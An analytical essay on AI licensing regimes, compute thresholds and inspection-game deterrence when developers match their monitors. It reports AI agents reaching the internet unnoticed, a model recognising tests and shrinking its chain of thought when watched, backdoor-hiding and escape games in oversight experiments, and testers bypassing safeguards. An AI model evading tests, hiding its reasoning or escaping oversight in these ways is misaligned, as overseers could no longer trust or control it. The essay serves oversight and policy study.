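# Enforcing AI compute and agent licences when developers are as capable as the monitor

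## What is a licence for AI training or agents, and do any exist?

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. An authority grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. Governments license doctors, banks and nuclear power stations. An AI licensing regime would also license companies that train large AI models or run AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human supervision. A monitor, which could be a regulator, an auditor or an international body, would have to check that licence holders keep to their conditions.

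Monitoring AI licences would be unusual because the companies that need them may have staff, computers and AI systems as good as the monitor's, or better. Checks that rely on the monitor outwitting the developer may therefore fail, though counting the machines may still work if the monitor can enter the building.

No law described below requires a licence to train an AI model, and none treats agents as a separate category for licensing. China comes closest, with a review before AI services reach the public. In the United States, several bills and drafts would give the federal government some power to forbid AI activities, though how much varies considerably.

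### Licences and their milder relatives

Suppose a company plans to train a model larger than any it has built before. If it needs a licence, it cannot lawfully start until an authority agrees, and getting no answer does not count as permission. Registration, disclosure and liability rules let it start without permission. Under a registration rule, it only has to tell the government who it is and perhaps that the model exists. A disclosure rule also requires it to publish or hand over facts such as its safety plan, test results and accidents, and makes hiding them illegal. Under a liability rule, if someone is hurt, a court decides whether the company pays damages.

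A blocking power falls between disclosure and licensing, and under it the company may go ahead unless the government steps in. The difference between a blocking power and a licence matters a great deal when the monitor is less skilled than the developer. To use a blocking power, the monitor has to find and prove the danger itself, often within days, whereas a licence requires the developer to make its case first. This only partly helps the monitor, because an official who cannot follow the developer's argument may still grant the licence.

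### Training, chips and thresholds

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text or other data, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model by people or other software. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, and the compute used by a training run is the total number of operations it performs.

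A rule of thumb gives the size of a run. Text reaches a model in fragments called tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections, so

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A good 2023-generation AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which is 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. A run of 10^25 operations would need 3,000 chips for the same time.

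A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. Two figures recur in AI law, 10^25 and 10^26, and the example above falls between them. Lawmakers like thresholds because a company can estimate the number before training, and an outsider with access to the chips and records can check it afterwards. But the number is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and because it doesn't count the computation used to run the model after training.

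### What each licence could require

A training licence could apply to a company or to a single training run. To license a company, the authority would assess whether it is fit to do this kind of work, as it would for a bank's charter. A licence for a run would be more like a building permit. The developer would state in advance how many operations it intends to use, on which chips and in which data centres, how it will protect the finished parameters from theft, and when it will stop to test the model. The licence could lapse if a test went badly or the run exceeded its plan. Since developers often rent their chips, the data centre's owner might need a licence too. The authority could make a second decision when the developer wants to release the model.

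It is less obvious who should hold the licence for an agent. One company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may give that agent access to its own email and bank accounts. The licence could bind any of them. It might specify which tools the agent may use and what records its operator must keep, and require a named person responsible for the agent and a reliable way to stop it. Unlike a training run, which ends, an agent keeps changing as its operator updates the model or connects new tools, so its licence would need renewal, or at least new checks after each large change.

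Deciding when an agent licence should start to apply is also hard, because agents can do harm before public release, which seems the natural trigger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, says that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that those agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so a licence that applied only to products on the market would not have covered them.

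### The laws that exist

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and keep to it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These are disclosure duties, and a developer that has met them does not have to wait for approval.

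New York's RAISE Act adds a registration requirement. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration gives the state no power to decide on a company's next model. Illinois' SB 315 appears to be similar. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's office groups the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws that a federal bill would absorb.

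The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need permission to train and can continue while the Commission reads the notification. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, so the scheme combines disclosure with a power to block that applies late in the process.

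China's rules are based on the type of service rather than the amount of compute. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, officials review the service before its public launch and can delay it, so the filing works much like a licence for public release. It does not cover training, or a model that a company keeps for its own use.

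The United States already requires exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department to sell certain advanced AI chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then. These export licences left the use of chips largely unregulated. The roundup also reports that Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that the department issued an interim rule on this only on 16 November.

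### What the US proposals would let government forbid

Congress had passed no federal AI law when it recessed for the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues note that this result has made AI legislation more likely but has not settled what form it will take. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

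The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those at or above 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year.

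Accounts of what follows the pause differ:

- Stan writes that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.
- Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions plans that firms submit before development, and a final approval before public deployment.
- Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* has both an authorisation to develop or distribute and an approval for each model before deployment.
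- The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes only the approval before deployment.
- The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* speaks of permits for training.

Most of this is consistent if the bill requires both a charter for the company and an approval for the model. It is unclear whether a chartered company would need new approval before each training run. The bill would create a "training permit" in the strict sense only if the company had to wait for its training plan to be approved, rather than just submit it.

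The definition of superintelligence has also shifted. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than beating humans in most domains, so the ban could apply to more developers. Roll Call reports that the ban also covers systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Both the House bill (H.R. 10538) and the Senate bill (S. 5493) went to committee in September, and neither has become law.

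Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, a 2025 bill that has not become law, would require developers to cooperate with a government testing programme as a condition of deploying AI systems above 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Department of Energy would house the programme, which would include classified tests and deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. The bill text on congress.wiki also requires developers to hand over details of a system's training and design on request. A company that refused the tests could not release its model, but a poor result would not itself block release, because the duty is to take part in the tests, not to pass them. The bill would therefore compel access without creating a full licence, though the programme would also propose options for stronger regulation.

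Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. As of mid-September, the senators in the talks, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have.

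Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a narrower draft in October. Under it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only where there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The government would have to go to court and get a judge's approval for a block, whereas under the Senate version the company has to go to court to undo one. The government would therefore need evidence about a model that the company understands better than the government or the judge does. The draft remains a company's proposal to lawmakers.

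The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would license the outside reviewers of AI developers, not the developers themselves. Developers of the largest models would publish information, write risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, praises the government's power to revoke a reviewer's licence but asks for tools that would let officials act early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That request implies that the bill's power over developers begins very late. Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in The Straits Times, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

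Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these changes would require developers to ask permission.

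By contrast, The Standard reports that the White House's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

### The argument over licensing

The main argument for licensing is that it requires a decision before the danger arises. Liability works when a court can put a price on the harm and the company can pay it, but it works badly for a catastrophe that kills very many people or can't be reversed. Disclosure comes earlier than liability, but it reveals only what the company knows, and OpenAI's slow discovery of its own agents' activity suggests that the company may not know much at the time.

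Supporters add that voluntary restraint has already been tried. Sanders' office lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI did pause some training after incidents in late 2026, so that claim is too strong. But OpenAI chose when to pause and will choose when to resume, and the sponsors object to companies having that discretion. Casar told reporters that leaving companies to act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

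The main objections to licensing are that its scope would be too broad and that it would concentrate power. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has raised both. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, an authority that licensed capable models would be regulating a tool for law, medicine, science, journalism and software, a much wider remit than a drug regulator has. For example, the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on systems with the capacity to deceive humans, taken literally, might cover models already in ordinary use.

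One worry is that whoever grants the licences decides who may build the most important technology of the period, and can use that power for other ends. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* makes this point about the proposed department and calls it the danger of politicisation. Its comparison with the losses of Amtrak and the Postal Service is much weaker, and the column concedes that those losses do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Sanders also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of the companies.

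Changing the law to meet one of the two objections tends to make the other worse. A precise rule, such as a fixed number of operations, leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it goes out of date and covers the wrong models. A rule that officials can revise, or a test of whether a model is "safe", keeps up with the technology but gives officials the discretion that critics fear. The Sanders-Casar bill favours flexibility by adjusting its threshold every year. Anthropic's draft restrains officials through fixed harm levels and a judge, and would probably leave the government unable to act on a danger that it suspected but could not yet prove.

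Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill, some of them in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement because developers abroad would carry on. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would start whether or not any had been reached.

A government can still intervene in AI without a licensing law. In June 2026, the US government, which had no such law, forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite this as a sign of what officials would do with more power. Supporters can answer that officials already had the power, and that a licensing statute would at least have to state the grounds for using it and give the company a way to appeal.

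## In what ways can a developer match its monitor, and which checks then fail?

A developer can match or exceed its monitor in four resources: information about its own systems, skilled staff, computing power and AI systems. A matching developer is a licensed company that does so in all four. The leading AI companies already match or exceed today's government testing institutes in all four. How much that matters depends on what the monitor is trying to find out, because counting chips takes far less skill than judging whether a model is dangerous.

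### What developers have and monitors lack

Money alone would not remove the developer's advantage in information. The developer knows what data it trained its model on, which experiments failed and what its unreleased models can do. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside the companies, and that disclosure rules do not cover most of it. Companies used to be more open. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, data and training.

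Britain's AI Security Institute is among the best-funded government bodies that test AI models, and companies let it examine models before release. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be true if the companies share some of their methods but withhold the details. The companies decide how much to share, since the institute has no regulatory power. A licensing law could force them to open their records, but the monitor would then need staff who could understand those records.

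Those people are expensive. The New York Times reports that the British institute has roughly 100 employees and pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year outside its senior leadership. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Anthropic has about 5,300 staff and spent $1.7 billion on them in a single quarter.

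The British institute has £66 million a year. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI, has $10 million and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic spends $10 million on its staff in about 13 hours and £66 million in about five days. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in expertise, because nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff spending is stock and many of its staff are presumably not researchers. But the monitor has to watch several such companies at once.

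The budgets may grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the British institute an additional £120 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimates that the US centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has already given it. Representative Jay Obernolte put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. But IFP assumes a typical technical salary of about $195,000, so the centre would still offer most specialists far less than the companies can.

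The British institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP's plan for the US centre allows much less for computing, just under $6 million a year, or 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. If an hour on one AI chip costs $2, this would buy about 3 million chip-hours, around 4% of what a training run of 10^26 operations would use.

A monitor can test a model without repeating its training, so it needs only a fraction of the developer's chips. But in July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can lead officials to underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails a task after an hour of computation may succeed after a hundred hours, and the developer can more easily run the longer test.

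A testing institute generally has to ask the companies it tests for access to the best AI systems. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The British institute received Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. However, a developer's staff have a model before the monitor does, and other parts of government may wait even longer than the monitor. IFP reports that the US agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos weeks after its launch.

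AI systems also do some of the work of skilled staff. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This is the company's own estimate and doesn't measure the quality of the work. If it is roughly right, a comparison of headcounts understates the gap, and a company with more chips can also run more agents.

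### Counting, searching and judging

The simplest part of a monitor's job is checking facts, such as whether the number of chips in a data centre matches the delivery records, or whether the signature on a chip's report is valid. A chip signs its report with a secret number, and anyone who has the matching public number can check the signature in a fraction of a second. Forging a signature without the secret number is impractical even for a very capable company. An inspector needs access and basic training to make these checks, but doesn't need to be as skilled as the developer's engineers.

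Checks of fact can still fail. The company may refuse entry, someone may steal the secret number, or the records may omit some of the chips. An accurate answer can also stop being useful. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would, in two years, take about 10^25 at the slower rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the faster one. A monitor that enforced a threshold of 10^26 would then miss it, even if it counted every operation correctly. To set the right threshold, the monitor would have to know what models of each size can do, and the developers know more about that.

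A monitor also has to search for things a company may have hidden, such as undeclared chips or a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary use. Success in this search depends heavily on the relative skill of the two sides. The company can study the monitor's routine and pick a method of hiding that it misses, while the monitor has to consider every method. Unpredictable inspections offset only part of this advantage. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic of a training run spread over many small sites, but accepts that competent adversaries might defeat this. He also discusses regular interviews with AI researchers about their work, but an interviewer who knows less than the researcher may not notice what an answer leaves out.

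Better AI could make such searches harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that resists highly capable AI adversaries. Even if both sides use equally good AI, the developer has the advantage of knowing what it has hidden.

Judging whether a model is dangerous requires understanding how it behaves in situations that nobody has tried, and its developer has seen far more of its behaviour than an outsider has. But proving that a model is unsafe is much easier than proving that it is safe. The New York Times reports that testers at the British institute, which has only 100 people, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. If they had found nothing, however, the model might have been safe, or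 the testers might have failed to think of the right attack.

A licensing authority needs the harder of these two answers before it gives permission. Even when the developer has to argue for permission, the developer and the monitor may both miss the same flaw in the argument.

A monitor that is no more skilled than the developer can sometimes compensate by demanding more access. Barnett suggests that if rival states did not trust the devices that monitor each other's chips, they could insist on seeing everything the chips run. As a last resort, Barnett adds, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors need little skill to do this, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

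If a licence required a company to delete a model, even a monitor with more access could only watch it delete a copy, and could not establish that no other copy existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, small enough for a single portable drive.

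### Experiments with weaker overseers

The best direct evidence on mismatched overseers comes from experiments with AI models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to prevent or detect what a "Houdini" is doing. They paired models of different ability, recorded how often each side won, and rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini.

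The researchers used Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, to estimate how much general ability adds to skill in each role.

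General ability should help only up to a point. In noughts and crosses, two players who both know the best strategy always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues found that models playing a simple counting game stopped improving once they had discovered the winning strategy. Factual checks are probably similar, in that a developer's extra ability does not change the count once the inspector can count chips reliably.

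The four main games were less simple. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happens as models improve | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters barely do | 51.7% |
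| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, hiders faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, the AI barely does | 9.4% |

These percentages are projections from lines fitted to the results. They also assume that the overseer gets help from intermediate models where this improves its odds. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps at 80% each give 51% overall. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result, and the overseer still usually lost. Its success rate was higher in debate, but a judge who picked at random would be right half the time.

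Backdoor Code most resembles a search for something hidden. The Houdini alters a short program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong answer to one particular input. The Guard then reads the program and decides whether it looks suspicious. Stronger models did better as Houdinis mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those of weaker models. The 10% figure therefore overstates the evidence that clever systems are good at hiding things.

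In Wargames, more capable models were hardly any better at escaping. The overseer's poor odds must therefore be due in good part to the game's setup, in which a third model narrated events and decided who won.

A developer that matches its monitor is also a different case from an opponent 400 points ahead. When the two sides have equal general ability, the outcome depends on whether the task favours the hider or the seeker. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that initially favour the overseer and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. A licensing authority could follow this advice by writing conditions that it can check easily, even if it would ideally choose different ones.

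The study has limits as a guide to regulation. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, the games were short, and the models are now well behind the frontier. A regulator can demand documents and question staff, which the Guards could not, but it also has to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight has a chance p of permanent failure, Engels and colleagues note, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% risk every month, the chance of survival falls to one half in less than six years.

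### When tests stop giving answers

Some of the tests that monitors rely on reached their limits in 2026. METR, the evaluator that investigated the OpenAI agents, rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. A monitor could use such a test to establish that a model has passed the 16-hour mark, but not to tell whether its successor is slightly or vastly more capable. Longer tasks would help, but designing them and timing skilled people on them means paying experts for days or weeks of work on each task.

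A more serious problem is that models can recognise tests. Rodriguez says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in use. Testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, but Astra wrote much less of it after being told that someone was reading. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is second-hand and part of an argument for slowing AI down, so it may leave out qualifications in the testers' own reports.

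The developer is better placed to deal with this problem, because it can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use and look for the causes in its training, but it may not be able to solve it. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI called Astra well aligned on the basis of tests that the model could often recognise. A monitor that understood Astra as well as OpenAI did might therefore still be unable to tell whether the model was safe.

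Agents also create more work for testers, because a person or another AI has to read the whole record of an agent's actions. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, an agent might book the right flight but do something harmful in the process. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it had really solved a problem.

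Monitoring a model in use may run into the same difficulties as testing it in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says it is unclear whether such monitoring would become less reliable as AI systems grew more capable. The paper describes the task as easier in August 2025, because AI systems at the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assessment looks out of date given OpenAI's figures for the work its agents now do.

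### Keeping the monitor ahead

A government could try to stay ahead of the companies by giving its monitor large public computers, early access to every new model, and the power to delay release until it has finished testing. Britain already has large public computers and, by agreement with the companies, some early access to new models.

One argument for this is that it gives governments time to prepare. IFP says that the arrival of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the US government largely unprepared for AI that could carry out large cyberattacks. Officials hurriedly set up a task force and called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. With earlier access, they could have begun repairing vulnerable systems before others had the same tools. Another argument is independence. "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister,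 told The New York Times.

A competent monitor would also be cheap. IFP compares the institute's $84 million budget with the price of one F-35A fighter, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. This is a strong argument for funding the institute much better, but it doesn't show that either amount would put the institute ahead of the companies.

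Early access gives the monitor a model before the public gets it, but the developer has had it for longer. Delaying release doesn't change this, because while the monitor tests a model for three months, the developer can use it to build the next one. The monitor could catch up only if the developer stopped that work too, which would turn a delay in release into a pause in development. Rodriguez argues that pausing hurts a company more as AI takes over research, because rivals' agents keep working and improving.

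The government could instead build better models than any company, but this would cost far more than testing. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate about 75 times IFP's whole proposed budget for the US centre. The government would also have to buy chips and hire from the same small group of researchers as the companies.

For now, governments depend on the companies they test. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the US centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. According to the Associated Press story, companies can also limit the access of the private evaluators they invite in, or skip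 their evaluations. A licensing law could make access compulsory, which would be a large improvement even if the monitor were still less capable than the developer.

Giving the monitor access to models creates security risks. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, claims that the Chinese government may be stealing models from US companies and so may have fuller access to them than the US government does. This is a commentator's claim without public proof, but the risk of theft matters when deciding where to test models. If the monitor takes copies, thieves have another place to steal them from. If it tests the models on the developer's computers, it depends on the developer to provide the right model and enough computing power.

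The last objection is that a government with better AI than any company would have an exceptionally powerful tool, and no outside monitor could match it. Fist and colleagues oppose new regulatory machinery that is likely to be misused, and recent events in the United States partly support this worry. According to the Associated Press, officials have asked the US centre to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some interviewees feared that politics would affect its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

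A capable monitor doesn't necessarily influence the decision either. The US centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to take Mythos and Fable offline in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

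## How can inspection deter a developer as skilled as the inspector?

A monitor can prevent breaches without finding all of them. If a company would lose more from a detected breach than it would gain from an undetected one, it has a reason to obey, even if its engineers are better than the inspectors. Whether this deters the company depends on the gain, the penalty, how often inspectors visit, and how likely they are to recognise a breach when they examine it. The company's technical skill mostly affects the last factor.

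### The inspection game

The mathematics of inspection comes from the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items. The items might be products from an assembly line subject to an arms production limit, or earth tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, think this was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

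In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may profit from breaking a rule and chooses when to do so. This differs from quality control, where defects are not timed to avoid detection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys how the idea spread from arms control to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

### When a breach stops paying

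Let

- g be the company's gain from a breach that nobody detects,
- F be the penalty if the monitor detects the breach, on top of losing the gain,
- p be the chance that the monitor inspects while the breach is going on, and
- d be the chance that an inspection recognises the breach.

The monitor detects the breach with probability pd, in which case the company loses F. Otherwise the company gains g. On average, a breach brings the company

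(1 − pd) × g − pd × F.

If obeying the rule brings zero, a breach does not pay as long as this amount is zero or less, which means that

pd ≥ g / (g + F).

Avenhaus and Krieger derive the same condition for an inspector who spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods. The table gives the inspection rate that the condition requires. At exactly that rate, the company is indifferent between complying and violating, so a real programme should use a higher one.

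| Penalty compared with the gain | If inspections always recognise a breach | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 3 times | 25% | 50% | No rate is enough |
| 9 times | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 99 times | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Some entries have no solution because p cannot exceed 100%. If d is below g/(g + F), a company would still expect to profit from a breach even under constant inspection. Hiring more inspectors of the same quality would not change this. Deterrence would require better access or better methods for the monitor, or a heavier legal penalty.

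Avenhaus and Krieger apply the condition to a museum with night watchmen. The shift lasts 12 hours and a thief needs a quarter of an hour, so the night contains 48 periods in which a theft could happen. If a watchman always recognises a theft and the penalty is three times the thief's gain, he must cover a quarter of them, which means 12 rounds a night, or one an hour on average.

It is much harder to estimate g and F for an AI company. Suppose its managers believe that a few months' lead over their rivals is worth $50 billion, and the most the company could lose is $10 billion. The monitor would need at least an 83% chance of detecting breaches to deter them. The penalty is also limited, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

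The condition also assumes that a company loses its gain when the monitor catches it. A court can order a company to delete an illegally trained model, but the researchers will remember which methods worked. If the company keeps the whole gain, the condition becomes pd ≥ g/F. With a penalty three times the gain, the detection probability must then be at least 33% instead of 25%, and a penalty smaller than the gain never deters.

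Companies also differ in how much they stand to gain from cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, over whether one detection probability could work for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said that administrators who wanted a single probability were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An AI monitor would have the same difficulty. A company just behind the leader may have more to gain than one far behind, but a monitor that inspected it more often would have to defend itself against charges of bias.

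Still, the monitor needs estimates of g and F mainly to decide how many inspections to pay for. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model without false alarms, giving every period the same chance of inspection is optimal whether or not there are enough inspections to deter violations.

### Why cleverness doesn't help against a random choice

If a monitor picks inspection days at random, a skilled developer can't predict the next one any better than an unskilled developer can, even by studying every past visit. This is the main advantage of random inspection for a monitor that is no more skilled than the developer, because the probability of inspection, p, depends on the monitor's budget and legal powers rather than its skill.

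The company could still learn the date from a travel booking or a careless email, or, if it has very capable AI systems, by breaking into the monitor's computers. If inspectors have to wait at the gate for a day, the company also has a day to remove evidence. A monitor can deal with most of these problems by choosing dates at random at the last moment, with physical dice if necessary, and by having a legal right to immediate entry.

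A fixed quota of visits creates a subtler weakness, because a developer who counts the visits knows how many are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to a party that can count visits and break the rules several times. In the simplest version, where detection ends the cheating but brings no further penalty, the inspector's best policy is to inspect with a probability equal to the number of visits left divided by the number of periods left. With three visits left for twelve months, the chance of a visit this month is 3/12. If no visit takes place, next month's chance is 3/11.

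If the penalty for each breach is proportional to the gain from it, the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many breaches the inspector has already missed. A monitor that knows less than the developer can therefore choose its inspection dates well without knowing what has happened between visits.

Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the other party obeys as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, nothing deters the other party. An AI monitor with three visits a year might use them all by May and leave the company unchecked for the rest of the year. If the monitor instead made a separate random draw each month, with a 25% chance of a visit, it would still average three visits a year, and the company could never be sure that it had seen the last one. But about one year in thirty would pass without any visit.

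Commitment matters even when there is no quota. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a very heavy penalty could make up for a low chance of detection, which would save the state money. As Spengler recounts, the political scientist George Tsebelis replied that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed from outside. An inspector who decides each day whether to inspect will do so less often when companies behave well, and some companies will then start cheating again.

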